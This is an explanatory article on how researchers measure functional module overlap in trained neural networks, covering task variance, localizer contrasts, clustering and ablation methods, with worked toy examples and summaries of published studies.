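# Functional module overlap in trained neural networks: how it is measured and what it says about interpretability

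## What functional modules are and why their overlap matters

Functional module overlap is the extent to which a trained neural network uses the same internal parts for different tasks. Researchers measure it by identifying the parts the network depends on for each task and counting how many the tasks share. Neuroscientists are interested in it because they have long asked whether the brain divides its work among specialized regions, and in an artificial network they can record and alter every part. Overlap also interests interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks produce their outputs.

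### Networks, tasks and modules

A neural network is a large formula built from many small, similar pieces called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. One common function, the ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the outputs come close to the desired ones.

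A task is a set of inputs with a measure of success, and one network can learn several tasks at once. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons each on five rules of binary arithmetic. Each input was two seven-digit binary strings, a and b, and the network had to produce a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), each in its own block of outputs. They did not assign any hidden neuron to a particular rule.

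A functional module is the set of neurons or weights that a stated procedure assigns to one task. Different procedures can pick out different sets in the same network. Functional separation is also a matter of degree. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a system as functionally specialized if a function consistently recruits only part of it, and as possibly modular if that specialization is very pronounced.

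A structural module is a group of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest of the network, regardless of what they compute. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) look for such groups in the learned weights, without using data or activations.

One might expect functional and structural modules to coincide, but either can exist without the other. Take a network with four hidden neurons and two tasks. In task A the network must double a number x between −1 and 1; in task B it must double x and flip the sign. Two further inputs signal the current task: c_A equals 1 during task A and 0 otherwise, and c_B does the same for task B. The hidden neurons compute

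h₁ = ReLU(x + c_A − c_B)
h₂ = ReLU(−x + c_A − c_B)
h₃ = ReLU(x − c_A + c_B)
h₄ = ReLU(−x − c_A + c_B)

and the output is h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + h₄. During task A, h₁ is 1 + x and h₂ is 1 − x, while h₃ and h₄ are zero, so the output is 2x. During task B the first pair falls silent and the second pair produces −2x. Each task therefore has its own two neurons. Yet every weight has the same absolute size, and every hidden neuron connects to every input and to the output, so connection strengths give no reason to group h₁ with h₂ rather than with h₃. The network has two functional modules and no structural ones.

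For the opposite case there is experimental evidence. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two densely wired groups of 25 neurons. Each group received an image of one handwritten digit, and the correct answer depended on both digits, but in such a way that the groups needed to exchange only about one bit: whether a digit was odd or even. The experimenters controlled the fraction p of possible connections between the groups. Their measure of structural modularity, Q, compares the connections inside groups with the number expected under random wiring, and for this design it reduces to

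Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which runs from 0 with full wiring between the groups to 0.5 with none. Keeping about 11% of the connections gives Q = 0.4, a high value on that scale. Even above that level the groups specialized only weakly in their own digits, and specialization rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. An earlier version of the work, Béna and Goodman's *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used groups of 100 neurons and found little or no specialization at Q = 0.35. These are toy networks, and the exact thresholds probably do not carry over to others. They are enough to show that a wiring diagram can look modular while the functions remain mixed.

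### Ablation and double dissociation

To test whether a network depends on a neuron, and not just whether the neuron is active, researchers usually use ablation, which means disabling a part of the network and observing what changes. They replace a neuron's activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input, or they set a weight to zero. In the four-neuron network, setting h₁ and h₂ to zero makes the output zero throughout task A and leaves task B unchanged, while setting h₃ and h₄ to zero does the reverse.

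This two-way pattern is called a double dissociation. Damage to one part impairs function A but spares function B, while damage to another part impairs B but spares A. The idea comes from the study of brain damage, where Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* explains that half of the pattern is weak evidence, because a patient who fails one test and passes another may simply have found the first one harder. A second patient with different damage and the opposite result makes that explanation much less plausible. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

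Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe double dissociation as neuroscience's gold standard for establishing modularity. But *Systemic neuropsychology* points to work in which double dissociations arose in distributed networks that had no separable components in any strong sense. A double dissociation is good evidence that two functions can fail separately, but weaker evidence about how the underlying system is organized.

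Researchers can ablate, or disable, exactly the neurons they choose in a network and repeat the experiment, whereas neurologists have to study whatever brain lesions patients happen to have. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six large language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. They disabled the neurons most important to one task and tested the model on another, for all 2,070 ordered pairs among 46 tasks, a comparison that neurologists could not reproduce with patients.

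### Why researchers look for low overlap

If each task had its own neurons, a researcher could study each set alone and then combine the findings into an account of the network. Filan and colleagues and the survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) both give this as a reason for wanting modular networks. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) add in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* that modules are more practical to study than single neurons, because large models contain too many neurons to examine one by one and a single neuron rarely means much on its own.

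Superposition is another reason to expect neurons to be shared. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the color of an object or whether a noun is plural. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small ReLU networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, and called this superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) shows by counting that when features outnumber neurons, some neurons must be shared. If a network represents 5,000 features with 1,000 neurons, at least one neuron must take part in representing five or more features.

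However, we cannot infer from superposition how much tasks overlap. Saha and colleagues distinguish between how features share neurons and whether one computation can be disrupted while another is left intact.

### The choices behind an overlap figure

Suppose a researcher has a network with 1,000 hidden neurons trained on ten tasks and wants to know how much the tasks overlap. Ten tasks make 45 pairs, so the answer will be 45 numbers or a summary of them. Before computing these numbers, the researcher has to make several choices, each of which can change the result.

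One choice researchers make is the unit, which could be neurons, weights, or larger pieces. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the larger pieces are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP blocks, which are layers of ordinary neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) analyzed the same models and tasks with both larger pieces and neurons, and the overlap depended on the unit. The sets of heads and blocks for different tasks shared most of their members, whether or not the tasks were related (each model had between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks). When the units were neurons, which numbered between 229,376 and 350,208 per model, only the sets for closely related tasks overlapped. Saha and colleagues instead assign functions to subspaces, which are sets of directions in the space of activations, where a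 single direction can mix many neurons.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. One of the five rules that Shi and colleagues used, a(a + b), is the sum of a² and ab, which the network also learned as separate tasks, so some sharing would be unsurprising. Han and colleagues took their 46 tasks from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain (language and formal, social and physical reasoning), so they could compare overlap within and across domains.

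The assignment rule then gives every unit an importance score for every task. The score may come from activity, from ablation, or from a faster approximation to ablation. Li and Subramani applied two such approximations to the same task and compared the selected heads and blocks by the Jaccard index, which is the number of members the two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. The average was 0.23. Two different tasks scored 0.56 under one of these methods, so in that comparison changing the method altered the set more than changing the task did. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, also found that rules that group neurons by their responses to inputs seldom agreed with rules that group them by their effects on outputs, although rules of the same kind usually agreed with each other.

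Scores are continuous, so the researcher also needs a cut-off to decide which neurons belong to a module. In the running example, if each module contains the top 100 neurons for its task, the ten modules can fit within the 1,000 neurons without sharing any. If each contains the top 250, the modules have 2,500 members in total, so each neuron belongs to 2.5 modules on average and some overlap is guaranteed whatever the network has learned.

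The overlap measure turns two sets into a number. If two modules of 100 neurons each share 40, their Jaccard index, which divides by the number of distinct neurons in the two modules combined, is 40/160, or 0.25. Their overlap coefficient, which divides by the size of the smaller module, is 40/100, or 0.40. Shared membership may not be the only thing worth measuring, because two modules can have few connections in common and still partly reproduce the model's behavior on each other's tasks. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) computes the Jaccard index for connections and also tests how well the connections selected for one task reproduce the model's behavior on another.

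A raw overlap figure then needs a baseline. Two sets of 100 neurons drawn at random from 1,000 share 10 on average, so 40 shared neurons is four times the chance level. For ablations, Li and Subramani used as their baseline the ablation of a random set of the same size and make-up, because removing enough of any network will hurt it. Han and colleagues used a weaker model as a baseline, repeating their analysis on GPT-2, an older model that performed no better than chance on their reasoning tasks. They found only the broad division between language and everything else, which suggests that the finer divisions in the stronger models depend on those models' ability to solve the problems.

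The last choice is which networks to compare. Many studies vary a training constraint, which is anything added to training that limits the solution the network can reach. A sparsity penalty pushes many weights toward zero, pruning deletes weights, and dropout turns off random neurons during training. Soligo and colleagues gave each neuron a position and penalized longer connections more heavily. Because training starts from random weights, two networks with identical settings can end up different, so one network per setting is not enough. Shi and colleagues trained 30 networks for each penalty setting in their main comparison.

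The choices in three of these studies look like this side by side:

| Choice | Han and colleagues | Li and Subramani | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neurons in MLP blocks | Heads and MLP blocks; separately, neurons | Single weights |
| Tasks | 46, in four domains | Six | Five rules per task family |
| Assignment rule | Attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of ablation | Two approximations to ablation | Zeroing each weight, or a gradient-based estimate |
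| Cut-off | Top 0.1% | Top 10% on each example, kept if selected in at least half of the examples | Top 25% in each weight matrix |
| Overlap measure | Jaccard index | Jaccard index | Count of weights selected for each combination of rules |
| Baseline | GPT-2 | Random sets of matched size and type | Networks trained without the penalty |
| Networks compared | Six language models | Five language models | One design under several penalties |

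With so many settings in play, an overlap of 0.25 in one study and 0.10 in another may reflect nothing more than different cut-offs.

### Interpretability as a separate quantity

Interpretability here provisionally means the extent to which a person can examine and understand how a network produces its outputs. Soligo and colleagues use a similar definition and distinguish interpretability from explainability, which is an outside account of how outputs follow from inputs, usually produced after training. They also cite two ways of making the idea more concrete: whether a person can predict the model's output, and whether the parts of the model are understandable.

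Interpretability in this sense is different from overlap. The researcher with 1,000 neurons and ten tasks can compute all 45 pairwise overlaps from lists of the neurons in each module, without knowing what any neuron does. To measure interpretability, the researcher would have to test what a person can learn from the network, for instance by asking someone who has studied one module to predict how the network will respond to a new input.

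## Assigning neurons to modules from their activations

One way to assign neurons to tasks is to run the network, record every neuron, and look for neurons whose activity depends on one task more than on others. These methods do not require altering the network, so they also work on recordings from animals, and several come from neuroscience. Their common weakness is that activity is indirect evidence of a neuron's role in a task, because a neuron can respond strongly during a task that the network would perform equally well without that neuron.

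### Task variance

Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) introduced a measure called task variance in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*. They trained a network with 256 recurrent neurons, which feed into one another so that activity unfolds over time. None of the neurons had an assigned role. The network learned 20 tasks, mostly modeled on laboratory experiments with animals, and a separate input signaled the current task. In the "Go" tasks, the network had to respond in the direction of a stimulus, and in the "Anti" tasks, in the opposite direction. In the decision tasks, it had to pick the stronger of two stimuli, sometimes after a delay, and in the matching tasks, judge whether two successive stimuli belonged together.

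The task variance of neuron i in task A is

TVᵢ(A) = average over trials j and times t of [rᵢ(j, t) − r̄ᵢ(t)]²

where rᵢ(j, t) is the neuron's activity at time t of trial j, and r̄ᵢ(t) is its average activity at that time over all trials. The trials cover the range of possible stimuli. Yang and colleagues turned off the random noise that the recurrent neurons normally receive, so that this noise would not inflate the variance.

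Task variance measures how much a neuron's activity depends on the stimulus. Suppose that a neuron's activity at one moment in four trials of a task is 0, 0, 2 and 2. The average is 1 and the variance is 1. If its activity in four trials of another task is 2, 2, 2 and 2, the variance is 0, even though the neuron is more active in that task.

Repeating the calculation for all 20 tasks gives each neuron 20 variances. Yang and colleagues divided each neuron's variances by its largest variance, so a neuron with variances of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 in three tasks gets the profile 1, 0.5, 0. A neuron with variances of 0.08, 0.04 and 0 gets the same profile, because the division removes differences in overall strength. The division would also give nearly silent neurons a profile, so the researchers first dropped every neuron whose variances added up to less than 0.001.

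They then grouped the profiles with k-means clustering. This algorithm starts with k centers, assigns each profile to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its profiles, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. The researcher has to supply k, and Yang and colleagues chose it by silhouette score. For a neuron that lies closer to its own cluster than to any other, the score is

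1 − (average distance to neurons in its own cluster) / (average distance to neurons in the nearest other cluster).

A neuron at an average distance of 0.2 from its own cluster and 0.8 from the nearest other cluster scores 0.75. Yang and colleagues averaged the scores over all neurons for each k from 2 to 30 and kept the k with the highest average. Because the search starts at 2, it returns at least two clusters even for a network whose neurons form no groups. Across 256 networks with different settings, the selected k ranged from 2 to 30.

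The network that Yang and colleagues examined most closely had about 15 clusters. To check whether the clusters mattered to performance, they lesioned them one at a time, setting the outgoing weights of a cluster's neurons to zero, and retested the network on all 20 tasks. One cluster specialized in the Anti tasks, and two others in decisions about one input channel each. Another was selective in decisions about both simultaneous stimuli and stimuli separated by a delay. The clusters therefore corresponded more to processes that several tasks share than to single tasks. A task's functional module can consist of several clusters, and two tasks' modules overlap when they share clusters.

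Later lesion experiments support this reading. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), lesioning one cluster harmed only the tasks with a delayed response. In those tasks, the lesion disrupted the network's activity during the response but left it largely intact while the stimulus was present. A lesion tests whether the network can perform a task without a given cluster. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* (2023) adds a test of whether a cluster can perform a task alone, by keeping it active and cutting off the others. *Decoding the Enigma* (Sikarwar and Zhang, 2023) reported specialized clusters in both recurrent networks and transformers trained jointly on ten working-memory tasks.

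### Fractional task variance

A profile over 20 tasks is awkward to use when the question concerns only two of them. For a pair of tasks, Yang and colleagues computed the fractional task variance:

FTVᵢ(A, B) = (TVᵢ(A) − TVᵢ(B)) / (TVᵢ(A) + TVᵢ(B))

The score runs from −1, for a neuron that varies only in task B, to 1, for a neuron that varies only in task A. A neuron with variances of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B scores (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. A neuron with a variance of 0.5 in each task scores 0.

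Plotting the scores of all neurons that are active in at least one of the two tasks gives a histogram, which is an overlap distribution over neurons for a single pair of tasks. Two peaks at the ends mean that most neurons vary in one task and hardly at all in the other. A single peak in the middle means that most neurons vary about equally in both. Twenty tasks make 190 pairs and therefore 190 histograms, in which Yang and colleagues informally distinguished five typical shapes:

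| Shape of the histogram | Relationship between the tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks at both ends, little between | Mostly separate neurons | Responding away from a stimulus; picking the stronger of two |
| Strongly skewed to one side | One task's neurons are a subset of the other's | Picking the stronger stimulus, with and without a delay |
| One broad peak around 0 | Shared neurons, in varying proportions | Picking the stronger stimulus, with and without a second channel to ignore |
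| Peaks at both ends and at 0 | A private group for each task and a common group | Judging by channel 1 and ignoring channel 2; the reverse |
| Many neurons at the ends, the rest spread out | Private neurons and a mixed remainder | Responding when two categories match; responding when they differ |

The histogram with three peaks also allowed a more precise lesion test. Both tasks present the same kind of two-channel stimuli, and the task signal determines which channel counts. When Yang and colleagues lesioned the neurons that varied mainly in the channel 1 task, the network could no longer perform that task but could still perform the others. Lesioning the neurons at the opposite end of the histogram had the same effect on the channel 2 task. Lesioning the middle group impaired performance on all the decision tasks, so at least in this network, the peaks separated neurons with different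 roles.

To check whether such peaks depend on individual neurons or only on the overall pattern of activity, Yang and colleagues used a baseline in which they multiplied the activity by a random orthogonal matrix. This mixes all the neurons together but preserves the distances and angles between patterns of activity. The resulting histograms looked clearly different from the originals, so the original peaks do depend on how functions line up with neurons. Because of this dependence, a single middle peak doesn't rule out that the functions are separate in some other way. This matters for networks with the tanh activation function, which levels off at −1 and 1. For one pair of unrelated tasks, Saha and colleagues counted 30% of neurons as specialized with tanh and 74% with softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU.

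The score also does not reflect how large the variances are. A neuron with variances of 0.9 and 0.1 and one with variances of 0.009 and 0.001 both score 0.8 and count equally in the histogram, although the first may have far more influence on the output.

### Localizer contrasts

Task variance suits small networks with a fixed list of tasks and an explicit task signal. A language model has neither, so researchers have borrowed the functional localizer from brain imaging. To find the language areas of a person's brain, neuroscientists record activity while the person reads sentences and lists of non-words, then select the areas that respond more to the sentences. The comparison with non-words cancels activity that comes from reading letters of any kind.

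AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same contrast to language models in *The LLM Language Network*, using 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words. They recorded the numbers that each transformer block passes to the next. These numbers, usually called units, are different from the neurons inside the MLP blocks. A model with 32 blocks and 4,096 units per block has 131,072 units.

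For each unit they compared the size of the activations in the two conditions with Welch's t:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average activation sizes for sentences and non-words, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stimuli. If a unit averages 1.0 for sentences and 0.7 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both conditions, t is about 6.6. The units with the highest t-values form the module. In the 32-block model, the top 1% is 1,310 units.

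This rule always returns a module, since some units must have the highest t-values in any network. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore ablated the selected units in ten models and compared the damage with that from ablating equally many random units. Ablating the top 0.125% reduced scores on three language benchmarks by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, against 0.1 for random units, so the models did need the selected units for language. With the top 1% ablated, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", but it still produced the usual ending after a random ablation.

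AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated the procedure with localizers for two other brain networks, one that responds to demanding problems and one that responds when people think about others' mental states. Only three models showed specialization for reasoning, and only four for social inference.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, had even less encouraging results. They tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Their social localizer contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about misleading photographs, and their mathematical localizer contrasted hard with easy arithmetic. They ablated the top 1% of units and, as controls, random units and the units with the lowest activation. Ablating the top units did no significantly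 greater damage than the controls on any benchmark, and on a set of mathematics problems, ablating the least active units did significantly more damage than ablating the top ones. Ablating units from the mathematical localizer also hurt performance on the social tasks more than ablating units from the social localizer.

Differences in scoring may explain part of the discrepancy between the two studies. Jamaa and colleagues required the models to generate an answer, while AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probabilities of given answers. Jamaa and colleagues suspect that their stimuli were too narrow. It would be premature to conclude that the models have no reasoning modules, because Han and colleagues found largely separate neurons for formal and social reasoning, using models of at least 24 billion parameters and a method that estimates the effects of ablation.

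Localizers work better when the contrasted inputs differ only slightly. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 67 points of English grammar, using pairs of minimally different sentences, one grammatical and one not. It split the 1,000 pairs for each point into halves and localized the top 1% of units on each half separately. The two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the point of grammar. Random sets would share 1%, as did sets localized from grammatical sentences with arbitrary labels. The overlap between halves also gives a ceiling for comparisons between tasks. If two samples of the same task share only 63% of their units, two different tasks that share 60% are practically indistinguishable.

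But stable units are not necessarily important to a model's accuracy. Ablating the selected units reduced accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average reduction ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between how stable the units for a point of grammar were and how much ablating them reduced accuracy on it.

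### Unsupervised module discovery

With a localizer, the researcher decides in advance which functions to look for. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, let an algorithm group the neurons and the inputs at the same time. They ran a varied set of prompts through three Qwen2.5 models and stored the results in a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each prompt. Each entry is the neuron's average activation on the prompt, rescaled so that neurons are comparable. The algorithm divides the neurons into K groups U₁ to U_K and the prompts into K groups S₁ to S_K, and pairs each group of neurons with a group of prompts. It tries to maximize the product of two quantities:

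ξ = average activation over all neuron–prompt pairs that fall in the same module
B = K / Σₖ 1/(|Uₖ| · |Sₖ|)

ξ is high when neurons are active on the prompts of their own module. On its own, it would favor a few tiny modules with extreme activations and one enormous module, and B counteracts this. With four neurons and four prompts, two modules of two neurons and two prompts each give B = 2/(1/4 + 1/4) = 4, whereas one module of three neurons and three prompts and another of one neuron and one prompt give B = 2/(1/9 + 1) = 1.8.

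The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering. It moves each neuron in turn to the module where the product is highest, does the same for each prompt, and repeats both rounds until no assignment changes. For the 7-billion-parameter model with ten modules, it reached a product of 25.2 on the scale that Yu and colleagues report, compared with 16.9 for the best of five standard clustering methods. This gap is expected because the standard methods are not designed to maximize that product.

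As a more independent test, Yu and colleagues computed each prompt's average activation in each of the ten modules, then trained a simple classifier to predict from these averages which of seven categories, such as coding or translation, the prompt came from. The classifier was right for 75.4% of new prompts, compared with 73.4% when the modules came from the best standard clustering method. The modules therefore carry information about the type of prompt, but only slightly more than modules found by cruder methods.

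None of this measures how much the functions overlap, because Yu and colleagues require every neuron to belong to exactly one module. The overlap between modules is therefore zero for any network, including an untrained one, and would be zero for a table of random numbers. For example, a neuron might have an average activation of 0.51 on coding prompts and 0.50 on mathematics prompts. If the two modules are equally large, the algorithm will tend to place the neuron with coding, and the final grouping will not show its role in mathematics. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction is a simplification and suggest looking afterwards for other modules in which a neuron participates.

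Yu and colleagues also present a heatmap in which each group of neurons is most active on its own group of prompts. The algorithm selected the groups to produce this pattern, so the pattern cannot show that the network is divided in the same way. A fairer test would fix the groups of neurons, measure their activity on prompts the algorithm had not processed, and compare the contrast between groups with the contrast the algorithm produces from shuffled activations. Ablating each module would then test whether the functions can fail separately, but Yu and colleagues do not do this in their main experiments.

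### Two hard cases

Small changes to the earlier four-neuron network show where activation-based assignment goes wrong. That network had to output 2x during task A and −2x during task B. Task variance assigns the neurons in the original version correctly. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the neuron h₁ equals 1 + x during task A, which has a variance of 1/3, and is zero throughout task B. Its fractional task variance is therefore 1. The neuron h₂ also scores 1, and h₃ and h₄ score −1.

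Now let the task signals pass through two additional neurons, g_A = ReLU(c_A − c_B) and g_B = ReLU(c_B − c_A), and let g_A − g_B take the place of c_A − c_B in the formulas for h₁ to h₄. The network still computes the same outputs. Add one more neuron, h₅ = ReLU(3(x + g_A − g_B)), with no outgoing weight. The neurons that matter here then compare as follows:

| Neuron | Variance in A | Variance in B | FTV | Mean in A | Mean in B | Output in task A after zeroing the neuron |
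|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | x − 1 |
| h₅ | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2x (unchanged) |
| g_A | 0 | 0 | undefined | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron h₅ varies more than any other but has no effect on the output. Task variance still assigns it to task A, and after normalization its profile is identical to that of h₁. A localizer that contrasts task A with task B can't separate the two neurons either, because tripling a neuron's activity triples both its mean and its standard deviation, so h₅ gets the same t-value as h₁. Lesioning the whole cluster doesn't reveal the error, because task A fails when h₁, h₂ and h₅ are removed together, whether or not h₅ contributed. A real network will rarely contain a neuron with no outgoing weight, but a neuron with very small outgoing weights, or one whose effects cancel out later in the network, poses the same problem to a lesser degree.

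The neuron g_A has the opposite problem. It equals 1 throughout task A whatever the stimulus, so its task variance is zero and the method of Yang and colleagues would drop it before clustering. Yet setting it to zero makes h₁ cancel h₃ and h₂ cancel h₄, so the output during task A is zero for every x. Task B is unaffected. Judged by ablation, g_A belongs to task A more clearly than any other neuron in the network. Yang and colleagues note that their measure excludes neurons that respond only to the task signal. Since their networks receive that signal throughout every trial, such neurons could well occur in them.

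A localizer can find g_A, but only with a suitable control condition. It can contrast task A with task B, because the neuron is active in only one of them, but it would miss the neuron if it contrasted hard with easy trials of task A, because the neuron is equally active in both. The mathematical localizer of Jamaa and colleagues contrasted hard with easy arithmetic, so it would miss any unit that both require equally. This may partly explain why the most selective units in their models were not the ones that mattered most, although their experiment cannot separate this explanation from the others.

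## Assigning neurons to modules by ablation

Ablation handles both of these hard cases correctly because it measures a neuron's effect on the output directly. But the result depends on what value replaces the activation and on whether other neurons can compensate for the loss.

### From single scores to a module

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a metric for each task, such as accuracy, and measure the intact network on a set of examples.
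2. Ablate one neuron, run the same examples again, and record how far the metric falls on each task. This fall is the neuron's importance score for the task. Restore the neuron and repeat with the next one.
3. Rank the neurons by their scores, separately for each task.
4. Keep the neurons above a cut-off as the candidate module.
5. Ablate the whole candidate module at once and measure every task on new examples. Do the same with random sets of equally many neurons.

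The last step needs new examples because the ranking favors neurons whose scores were inflated by chance. Suppose 1,000 neurons have no effect on a task, but chance variation gives their scores a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The top ten will score about 1.2 points or more. On new examples, their apparent effect will disappear.

A neuron's ablation score also depends on the metric. Accuracy changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong. Suppose the network answers correctly whenever a certain total exceeds 1, and three neurons each add 2 to it. Removing any one of them leaves a total of 4, so the answer is still right and each neuron scores zero for accuracy. If the metric is the total itself, each neuron scores 2.

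Dobs and colleagues (2022) used this kind of design in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*. They first trained one network to recognize faces and another to recognize objects. As *A tale of two lexica* recounts, each network did worse than the other on the task it wasn't trained for. This suggests that the two tasks call for different features, but not that a single network would keep those features apart. To test that, Dobs and colleagues trained one network on both tasks and ranked its filters by how much the network's error on each task rose without them. A filter is a group of neurons that apply the same weights to different parts of an image. Removing the top-ranked face filters as a group harmed face recognition much more than object recognition, and removing the top-ranked object filters did the reverse. Nothing in the network's design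 separated faces from objects, so this double dissociation must have come from training.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A set of neurons is necessary for a task if the network cannot perform the task without it. The set is sufficient if the network still performs the task after the researcher ablates all the other hidden neurons. In the original four-neuron network, h₁ and h₂ together are necessary and sufficient for task A. In the extended network, g_A is necessary but not sufficient, because it affects the output only through h₁ to h₄.

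The results of both tests depend on the size of the set. A set containing 990 of a network's 1,000 neurons will probably be both necessary and sufficient for every task, so passing both tests is not evidence of specialization. The tests are informative when the set is small and random sets of the same size give a different result.

The sufficiency test is also the more disruptive of the two. To test whether 100 of 1,000 neurons are sufficient, the researcher has to ablate the other 900, and the remaining neurons then receive inputs unlike any they received in training. A failure is therefore harder to interpret than a success, because the module may be incomplete, or it may contain the right neurons but be unable to work under such unusual conditions.

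### What replaces the activation

A researcher can replace an activation with zero, its mean, or a counterfactual value, which is the value it takes on a different input (activation patching). These choices can lead to different modules, even in the extended version of the four-neuron network. The table gives the network's mean squared error after a single ablation, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1 and both tasks equally common. The intact network makes no errors.

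| Replacement value | h₁, task A | h₁, task B | g_A, task A | g_A, task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Mean over the same task | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over both tasks | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Value on another input from the same task | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value on an input from the other task | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Replacing a neuron's value with one from the same task removes only its information about x. The neuron g_A carries no information about x, so it scores zero, and the researcher makes the same mistake as with task variance. Using a value from the other task also removes the neuron's information about which task is under way. Both neurons then matter in both tasks, because during task B the replacement turns on neurons that should be silent. Zero ablation assigns both neurons to task A alone, but only because both are zero when task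 A is not under way.

Replacement can also push activations outside their normal range. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 5 and 6, and the neurons in the next layer have learned constants that offset it. Setting the activation to zero changes the totals those neurons compute far more than any real input does, and some of them may become inactive or activate at the wrong time. The ablated neuron then gets a high score even if its variation between 5 and 6 carries no useful information. Replacing its activation with the mean, about 5.5, avoids this.

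But a mean can also be abnormal. The mean of g_A over both tasks is 0.5, although the neuron only takes the values 0 and 1. Counterfactual values occur on real inputs, but the combinations they produce may not. In the last row of the table, g_A and g_B both equal 1 during task B, which never happens in the intact network. No replacement value is neutral, so a researcher has to choose one that fits the question and report it with the scores.

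### Attribution patching

Exact scores are expensive for large models. Ablating neurons one at a time in the smallest language model that Li and Subramani studied would take 229,376 runs for every example. Attribution patching estimates all the scores from one run on the original input, one on the alternative input, and one backward pass, which is the computation that provides gradients during training. The score of neuron i is

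scoreᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ′) · ∂m/∂aᵢ

where aᵢ is the neuron's activation on the original input, aᵢ′ is its activation on the alternative input, and m is the task metric. The gradient ∂m/∂aᵢ is the rate at which the metric changes when the activation changes slightly. If the activation is 3 on the original input and 1 on the alternative, and the gradient is 0.5, the formula predicts that the replacement will lower the metric by 1.

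This prediction is exact if the metric changes at a constant rate between the two values, as it does for h₁ when the metric is the network's output. For g_A, the estimated score on a task A input is zero, even though replacing its value of 1 with its task B value of 0 changes the output from 2x to 0. A slight decrease in g_A lowers h₁ and h₂ by the same amount, and these changes cancel because the output contains h₁ − h₂, so the gradient is zero. The gradient does not reflect the full change because h₃ or h₄ becomes active only after g_A has fallen some distance.

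A common remedy is to average the gradient at several points between the two values. For x = 0.6, the gradient is 0 when g_A is between 1 and 0.6, and 2 when g_A is between 0.6 and 0. The average over the full range is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is the true change.

The estimate also fails when the metric has leveled off. The four-neuron network makes no errors, so its squared error is at its minimum and has a gradient of zero for every neuron. Attribution patching with that metric would find no important neurons. In a real network, the same problem can occur when the metric is the probability of the correct answer, on examples where the model assigns nearly all the probability to one answer.

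Han and colleagues checked their attribution patching scores by disabling the selected neurons. This check can identify neurons that were wrongly included, but not those that were missed.

### Redundant neurons

Even exact ablation gives the wrong assignment when one neuron can substitute for another. Suppose that neurons u and v both carry the same positive signal s, and that the rest of the network uses whichever is larger, max(u, v). Setting either neuron to zero leaves the result at s, but setting both to zero makes it 0 and the task fails. Each neuron therefore has a score of exactly zero, and the procedure assigns neither to the module. A more sensitive metric would not help, because ablating either neuron alone does not change the output.

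Now suppose there is also a neuron w that makes a small correction, and ablating it lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points. It has the highest score of the three, so a one-neuron module would consist of w alone. The 2-point drop could make this module look like a modest success, but it fails the sufficiency test because the network doesn't work when w is the only neuron left.

Testing pairs would find u and v, but 1,000 neurons make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Removing neurons one at a time and recomputing the scores after each removal takes less computation. Once u is gone, v scores highly. But the researcher has already discarded u as unimportant, and would have discarded v instead if v had come first.

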